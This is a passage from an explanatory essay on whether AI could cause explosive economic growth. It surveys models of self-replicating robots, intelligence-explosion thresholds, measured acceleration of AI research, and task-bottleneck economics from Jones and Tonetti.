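where a is the growth rate without any delay. Suppose a is 0.8, which would double output in about ten months. A delay of half a year lengthens the doubling time to 14 months. If machines then became ten times as productive, it would fall only to three and a half months, so growth would be about four times as fast instead of ten. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Robots working day and night could shorten that, though concrete still has to set.

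Chip factories may be harder to copy. In a discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chip production could hold everything else back because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of total capital, but he had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables. Even with a small share of spending, chips could still limit growth if nothing can replace them.

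Oil would run short early. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most reserves. If plants ran day and night, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would take 1.5 years to double, compared with 0.9 years for one powered by cheap fossil fuels. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, which Binder acknowledges is too little. Metals are a smaller problem at first, because mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher extraction costs would add little to total costs.

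Power stations also have to produce enough energy to build more power stations. Present-day solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. In his fourth part, Binder sketches panels designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. They would generate the energy used to make them in about ten days. Once he includes construction delays and the energy needed to build the factories, the energy system could double in 16 days at best. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale, and the 16-day minimum applies only to energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and would probably take longer to double.

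Growth this fast would soon run out of land. Binder estimates that the world now uses about 18 terawatts of power and that solar panels covering all land would supply about 6,000. Power use could double just over eight times before reaching that limit, which would take less than nine years at one doubling a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium for these panels would run out at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. By his figures, the copper needed would exceed known resources once panels covered a little over a quarter of the land.

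Forethought's limit on the number of robots is higher, at 100 trillion. It assumes that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and would need 100 watts each, like a human body. That much sunlight is more power than Binder gets from covering all land with solar panels, and his robots use about 1,000 watts each. On his figures, the limit would be about 6 trillion robots even if they used all the power.

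Forethought also estimates how fast robots could multiply before they reach the limit. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and five times. If robot costs fell at the slower end of that range, the time it takes the number of robots to double would shrink from a year to a few days before they reached the limit. At the faster end, it would fall below one second, which is impossible, so these cost trends are of little use for predicting growth over a billionfold increase in production.

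### Robots in late 2026

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses an estimate of roughly 10,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, or about one for every 800,000 people, though nobody keeps a reliable worldwide count. It also uses a scenario with a billion humanoids by 2050, which would require the number to double every 18 months on average. The most recent doubling of robots of all kinds took six years, according to Forethought.

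People still run the factories that make robots. Zaccone and colleagues treat production by robots as a hypothetical later stage, which can sustain itself only if robots produce new ones faster than old ones wear out. If a robot lasts five years, each would have to produce more than a fifth of a new robot a year, counting all the work in the supply chain.

Humanoid robot prices are already approaching the levels these growth estimates assume. In August 2026, Binder reported that the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla was aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But a cheap robot is useful only if it can do the work. The best systems at the time could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than building and maintaining a power station.

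Binder expects AI that can do all remote office work to be able to control robots too, since such work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the case where physical work instead needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. In its numerical example, people keep physical jobs for decades after AI takes over cognitive ones. The assumed ratio is very pessimistic, because replacing an hour of physical work would take about 280 times as much computing as Binder's central estimate for running a human brain for an hour.

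Even robots that could do everything would be few at first. If 10,000 robots doubled in number every year, they would take ten years to reach 10 million. A faster start would require existing industry to build many more of them, as in Binder's model of the transition, where today's factories build tens of millions within a few years.

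## Growth when AI does the research

Machines that copy themselves can multiply quickly, and they would multiply even faster if each generation improved on the last. AI that did research could improve its own software, the chips it runs on and most other technology. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

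### One equation, three outcomes

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much work AI can do on a given chip. The simplest equation for software that improves itself is

dS/dt = S^(1−β).

This is the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth with −β in place of B, so the growth rate is S^(−β). Growth is hyperbolic if β is below 0, exponential if β is 0, and slower than exponential if β is above 0. The table scales time so that the first doubling takes a year.

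| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | S becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | after 3.4 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years | never |

Self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. The software improves itself in all three rows, but in the bottom row its progress slows almost to a halt, even though it never stops improving and each gain helps with the next.

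This β combines two opposing effects: better software does more research, but the remaining discoveries are harder. The idea production function introduced earlier keeps them apart. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes

c · S^(λ−β),

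where c is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β goes back to measuring only how much harder each advance makes the next. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, because it adds AI workers without making them more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that was more useful.

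### Software, chips, production and other research

Software is only one part of the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

A simplified version shows where their condition for accelerating growth comes from. The amount of work AI can do depends on how much money people spend on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much work the software gets out of that computing. Suppose this AI labour increases by 1%, the number of people stays the same, and σ between tasks is 1. After the effects have worked through:

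- Output rises by f_Y percent, where f_Y is the share of production tasks that AI does.
- Software improves by f_S/β_S percent, where f_S is the share of software research that AI does and β_S measures diminishing returns in that field.
- Chips improve by f_H/β_H percent, with f_H and β_H defined the same way for chip research.
- TFP rises by f_A/β_A percent through all other research. Output rises by more than that once capital has caught up, so we divide by labour's share of income, 1 − α.

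Better software and chips add to AI labour directly. Higher output adds to it because a richer economy buys more chips. Growth accelerates if the original 1% leads to more than another 1%, which happens when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

Now put in numbers: β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6.

| What AI automates | Its term if AI does all of it |
|---|---|
| Production | 1 |
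| Software research | 1/1 = 1 |
| Chip research | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| All other research | 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 |
| Everything | 7.54 |

Davidson and colleagues report three thresholds for the share of work AI has to do. If AI does the same share everywhere, that share has to exceed 1/7.54, or 13%. If it works only on software and chips, it has to do 1/6 of that research, or 17%. If it works only on chips, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

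The thresholds are surprisingly low because of chip research, which contributes five of the 7.54 points. If β_H were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automating chip research alone would double to 40%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise to 20%.

Automating production alone cannot make growth accelerate. Even if AI did every production task, the production term would only equal 1 and growth would be steady, as in the Y = A·K economy. With these numbers, fully automating software research also brings its term to exactly 1, so growth would accelerate only if another loop contributed too.

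That helps explain the paper's simulation, which reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation has AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in each of the other sectors, with progress calibrated to recent trends in AI. In the simplified condition, the terms add up to 1.33, and most of the amount above 1 comes from automating 5% of chip research. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so the six years would start only once that happens. Reaching a singularity also requires the same equations to hold however good the technology gets.

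According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if we take 26% as f_S for the whole field, which is generous, AI would still have to do about 11% of the work in each of chip research, production and all other research to reach the threshold. It is easy to imagine AI doing 11% of chip design, but 11% is a lot for production across the whole economy, which includes farms, hospitals and building sites.

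The condition also doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. A company can use better software almost immediately, but a better chip may need a new factory, and a richer economy takes time to build more factories. An economy could meet the condition through chips and still accelerate slowly for years.

### Where the values of β come from

Economists estimate β by comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast the technology improves. If both grow at steady rates and λ is 1, then

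β = growth of research effort / growth of technology.

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, or 35% growth a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, growth of nearly 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, the same method gives 3.1.

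Chips have one of the lowest values of β in this literature, even though people often cite the 18-fold increase as evidence that ideas are running out. The value is low because, although research became much harder, chips improved by a far larger factor.

These numbers can't be applied directly to AI because, as Chan and colleagues explain, Bloom and his coauthors measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. AI that did every chip researcher's job would still need test wafers and production machines. If people accounted for half of spending on chip research, replacing all of them would make f_H about 0.5, so AI would have to do 40% of the researchers' work to reach a threshold of 20% of spending.

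Software's β is harder to pin down than either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the main estimates and adds one. The table converts each r into the β it would imply if λ were 1. (The ranges follow different statistical conventions, so only large differences in width mean much.)

| What the data cover | Central r | Range | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
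| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Language models, mainly the computing needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Language models, computing needed to train them | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. Whether software could accelerate on its own with a fixed number of chips depends on which estimate is right. The threshold for automation everywhere depends much less on this, varying only between 12% and 14% across the central estimates, because the chip term is so large.

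Most studies measure how much less computing AI software needs for training, but in the feedback loop, AI labour grows when the software needs less computing to run. Nobody knows whether research has the same returns in both.

Growth in computing power also confounds the historical estimates. AI companies expanded their computing power enormously during the years these estimates cover, and some software advances help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. Attributing all of those gains to software will overstate r in a world where the supply of chips is fixed.

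Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run and better tools for AI to use. The count of researchers is also unreliable, since some studies use the number of people who have published papers in a field. If people outside that group contribute much of the progress and their number grows at a different rate, the ratio will be wrong.

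The computing needed for experiments could also be a constraint. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if the computing used in experiments had to grow in proportion to that used in the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for both by the same factor. Small experiments already predict some results at much larger scale, so experiments may not have to grow this way, but the companies have the data that would settle the question.

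### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated how fast software progress might accelerate if AI did all AI research. They averaged earlier estimates from three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.39, where S is software quality, and each doubling of S takes 76% as long as the one before.

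They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

From then on, a year of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

The value of λ, 1.40, is suspect because it is above the usual limit of 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their results. The data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than either one separately, so it is better to lower λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39. This reduces β to 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would remove the acceleration entirely.

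The starting speed matters as much. Tadepalli's pooled estimate, discussed below, implies that efficiency doubles every nine months. Starting at that rate would double the original answer to nearly three years.

However, the calculation doesn't allow for an initial jump when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate around 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI used about 500,000 tokens to do a day's human work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models, and that so many researchers could find useful work at once.

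Another problem is that training a leading model can take three months or more, while each doubling from the third onwards would take less than three months, and the ninth about two weeks. AI might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training much faster, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much either would help.

Ord has shown why the length of the loop matters so much. Suppose AI capability starts at 1, and each new system adds the square of the previous one's capability. The levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite in the time a single step takes. With separate steps it always stays finite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period. But if each step takes three months, capability still rises more than three-million-fold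 in 15 months.

A true singularity therefore requires the loop to keep getting shorter, fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. He expects that if growth from such a loop accelerates at all, it would normally be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. This casts much more doubt on a literal "singularity within six years" than on the prediction of extremely fast growth before then.

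### More AI researchers, or better ones

The standard equation represents software quality with a single number, so a better researcher is equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model of October 2026 separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. With chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

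If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how quickly people do the rest. Improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks, so each task gets less. This second problem is easy to overlook because it can occur even when AI can do every task.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

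efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort).

Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

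No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from the *time horizon*, a measure by the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes successfully 50% of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates how working time is divided among tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After attributing 46% of the trend to software and the rest to extra computing, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

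In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

Which condition is harder to meet may be less certain than the simulations suggest. At the rate Tadepalli uses, AI should take over about two-thirds of the remaining human-only work in five months. In Anthropic's reported figures, the share of work that AI does not yet do under light supervision fell from 99% in March to 74% in August, a drop of only a quarter. Using that pace in Tadepalli's formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the capability returns to slightly below 1. Two figures from one company are weak evidence, and light supervision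 is a stricter test than completing a task half the time. But it would be premature to assume that the capability condition will be met.

Tadepalli's clearest result is that the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful thing to measure next. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

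### Acceleration measured so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) suggests that AI progress has sped up. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR staff spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

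*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

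We would expect progress to double in speed early in an intelligence explosion, but we would also expect this if r were well below 1. Adding a large number of AI researchers speeds up progress whatever the diminishing returns, and one year of data isn't enough to tell whether the pace will then keep rising or fall back.

The other finding is about how well OpenAI's models predict text. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that companies could use it to set shared safety limits.

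*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the four years before.

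That does not mean AI research became seven times as productive. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up, and the curve should flatten again. This explanation fits the timing well, and it fits the slow fall in the years before, when AI was plainly improving by other means.

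Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of this stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. So AI can get much better while loss barely changes, and a sudden fall in loss need not mean an equally sudden gain in ability.

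An earlier acceleration in AI progress shows how hard it is to separate causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, stayed on its old trend. New training methods seem to have caused that speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a later period and is better evidence for the research loop, because METR could examine how staff were using AI.

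### Why output has not sped up too

None of these measures tracks economic output. In the simplified model, faster AI progress raises output to the extent that AI produces goods and services or does research that makes other industries more productive. AI labour could grow tenfold with hardly any effect on the economy if nearly all of it went into improving AI.

We can use this to check how much AI contributes today. Suppose AI did 5% of all production tasks, the share assumed in the six-year simulation. In the model, with AI efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, better software alone would eventually add 4.6 percentage points to annual output growth, not counting any new chips. World output is growing by only about 3% a year. So 5% is a larger share than it sounds, and an economy that met the simulation's assumptions would probably already be growing much faster than ours.

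One explanation is that AI still does far less than 5% of production. Another is that extra AI labour adds little value on tasks AI already does well. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 1, so a company that gets 2.5 times as much AI work always gains from it. In practice, a law firm that can draft contracts 2.5 times as fast may still have the same number of clients and court dates. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still accelerate despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the result depends heavily on the speed of automation outside the AI companies.

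Research outside AI also adds to output slowly. If AI did 5% of that research, then with β_A at 3.1, doubling AI labour would raise TFP by only about 1% in the long run. If AI did all of it, the same doubling would raise TFP by 25%. Chan and colleagues caution that even then, technology might not advance much faster, because researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments, new supply chains and regulators.

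## Tasks that stay slow and hold back output

Slow work in courts, in laboratories and on building sites could keep faster AI from adding much to output. The size of this effect depends on the share of costs that AI removes and on how well an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In the article that Conversable Economist discusses, Jones explains this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines or computers would not have prevented.

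### What free software would add

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed. If σ is ½ and the free tasks used to account for a share s of costs, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. This follows from the production formula, which for σ = ½ becomes

1/Y = s/X₁ + (1 − s)/X₂,

where X₁ is the amount of work done on the tasks AI takes over, X₂ is the amount done on the rest, and both start at 1. The formula works like a journey with two legs, where each term is the time one leg takes. Making one leg instantaneous saves only the time that leg used to take.

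Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Eliminating half of all costs would double output, and eliminating 90% would raise it tenfold.

Each of these gains happens only once, so the growth rate it produces depends on how long it takes to arrive. A tenfold rise over nine years is growth of about 30% a year, which meets the threshold for explosive growth. Spread over fifty years, it is 4.7% a year. So weak links don't rule out a decade of explosive growth, but they prevent it from lasting.

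For other values of σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level:

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, hardly matters for software but matters a great deal once AI does most of the work. In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds because firms can also automate more tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is between a fixed set of tasks. According to Tadepalli, other models of AI and growth use values from 0.5 to 0.67. Tadepalli chose 0.61 for research tasks and considered values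 from 0 to 0.83.

Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because the price of computing fell faster than people found new uses for it.

The table leaves out the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose AI takes over half of all work, and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining tasks and does them as well as the people already there. Twice as many people then do those tasks, which doubles output relative to the table's figure. With σ at ½, output would be four times its original level instead of twice. This is the best case, because some displaced workers would need training first, as a translator would to rewire a house.

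### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti studied how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, the economy needs a fixed set of tasks, and firms use either machines or people for each one, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself brings little gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving at the task, whereas a person would not.

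For American business between 1950 and 2023, their accounting comes out roughly as

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

The left side is annual TFP growth. On the right, −0.1% is the combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines. On average, 35% of income went to machines, which improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

To get these numbers, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No such data existed, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. On average, its estimates put the share of tasks done by machines at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human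 tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. They found that at least 87% of TFP growth since then would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, and their share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to almost nothing in 2023, instead of rising to 42%, because more of what they produced would have been worth very little. (The 87% refers only to TFP. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of all past economic growth to automation.)

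The result is less sensitive to changes in σ than to errors in ChatGPT's estimates. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth is still 57%. With σ at 0.5, it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen. But if ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all of the effect disappears. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key weak link in their results. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved the old machines just as quickly if firms could never use them for anything new.

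If the finding is right, it supports both sides of the argument about AI. Making AI ever better at writing code would add little to growth, just as endlessly improving 1950s machines would have. But growth since 1950 came mainly from machines spreading to new tasks, and AI that could learn most tasks might spread much faster than any earlier machine.

### The last few tasks

Long-run growth depends on whether machines ever take over every task. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), summarizing their work, explains that growth may not become explosive even if AI replaces every researcher, because the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve continue to limit it. As everything else gets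 cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on those parts, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which people always do 5% of tasks. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Even if machines did the other 95% infinitely well, output would rise only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3, or 20-fold with σ at 0.5, before counting any gain from people moving to the remaining work. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5% of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

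If machines eventually did all tasks, output would follow the equation Y = A·K with A rising, and growth would explode. If machines kept taking over tasks but never did all of them, growth might or might not explode.

Jones and Tonetti simulated all three possibilities. In their model, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran it once with machines improving as quickly as they have across American business, and once with all machines improving as quickly as those in the computer industry. The table gives the March 2026 results for the in-between case.

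| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in output per person in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Feedback Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run | slowly approaches 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

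The feedback Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through research and automation, when total output rises by 1%. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at rate n, long-run growth in output per person is Φ·n/(1 − Φ). For example, if Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, long-run growth is 19%.

In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, which they describe as AI continuing the historical pattern, incomes by 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. Whether machines ever take over the last 3% of tasks makes no visible difference in this simulation for the next 75 years. In the fast simulation, it matters within decades, because income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task.

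Neither set of dates deserves much confidence. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with American output per person growing at twice its usual rate, which did not happen, so the economy is already behind the simulation. The slow simulation, with Φ at 0.95, is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the January draft, the historical calibration was on the other side of that threshold, and growth reached at least 5% within 75 years in every case. A few months of revisions changed which side the model was on, though growth stayed slow for decades in both drafts.

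The model's numbers have changed again since March. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who criticizes the model, reports that the newer version has a σ of 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040 in its fastest case. Jones also shows the 13% in his slides from May, where he calls the case "Moore's Law Everywhere". In the slides, growth is still no more than 3% several decades from now if past patterns continue. A lower σ on its own would slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

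### How fast automation would have to go

Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the model's timing. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots about as capable as a typical worker by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this reading, machines in the slow simulation don't become that capable until the 2040s or later, and this difference in dates explains almost all of the disagreement about growth.

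Jones and Tonetti's equations show how fast automation would have to be. As long as machines' share of income stays the same and nothing else is changing productivity,

growth in output per person = improvement in people's own work + x/(1 − σ),

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, each additional 1% of remaining tasks adds about 1.4 points of growth.

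| Growth in output per person | Share of remaining tasks automated each year (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | 6% |
| 30% a year | 17% |

Historically, machines took over 1.7% of remaining tasks a year across American business and 4.2% in the computer industry. Growth of 10% a year would require automation at nearly four times the rate for American business, and growth of 30% would require about ten times that rate. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and ten years of automation at the tenfold rate would reduce their share to about 3%.

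These rates are high but have precedent within a single field. In Anthropic's figures, the share of research work that AI could not yet do under light supervision fell by a quarter in five months, a pace that would automate half of the remaining work each year. But those figures cover one kind of office work at one AI company, and the whole economy, including hospitals, farms and construction, would have to sustain a third of that pace.

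*Bridging Distant Ideas* notes that in the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation can lead to a singularity despite bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's equation suggests why speed matters so much. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady, however large that share is. For growth to keep accelerating, that share has to keep rising, and the share of tasks left to people has to reach zero before output can become infinite.

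### Working around the slow tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that innovators would ignore the tasks that were holding everything back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines for all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in reality companies could earn enormous profits by improving machines for the scarcest tasks. Coey also points out that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that AI could change parameters that are fixed in the model, such as how well researchers build on earlier discoveries.

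*Data-Driven Automation* formalizes the argument about incentives. When σ is below 1, firms put more capital into the tasks machines do worst, since those tasks limit output. Using machines for those tasks generates data that makes the machines better at them, and automation continues until machines do everything. This depends on machines being able to learn the tasks from data, and on firms being willing to use machines that are still bad at them, which hospitals may be unwilling to do.

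Teaching and nursing have long been expensive, so there was already a large profit to be made by automating them. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after teams raced driverless cars for the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Coey's argument is strongest if AI can do tasks that were previously too hard to automate, which is plausible for many office jobs and less certain for physical and personal care.

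Firms can also reorganize the work itself. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row without a person in between, which the paper calls a chain. Firms may then benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if that joins two chains and avoids handing the work back and forth. A small improvement in AI may therefore bring little benefit until it makes a longer chain possible, when the benefit jumps. The paper's June version finds that firms' use of AI already shows this pattern.

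This is a real problem for estimates that add up savings task by task. But chains only help with steps where firms can accept lower quality. Radiology is an example of work where they can't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they are paid more, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

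Checking AI's work may be the hardest step to remove. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, is enough to prevent a singularity. In the simple formula, that 1% does rule out infinite output, but output could still rise 100-fold with σ at ½, or about 7-fold with σ at 0.3, before growth slowed. If the transition took fifteen years, even a 7-fold rise would mean growth of about 14% a year, the fastest in history.

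### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

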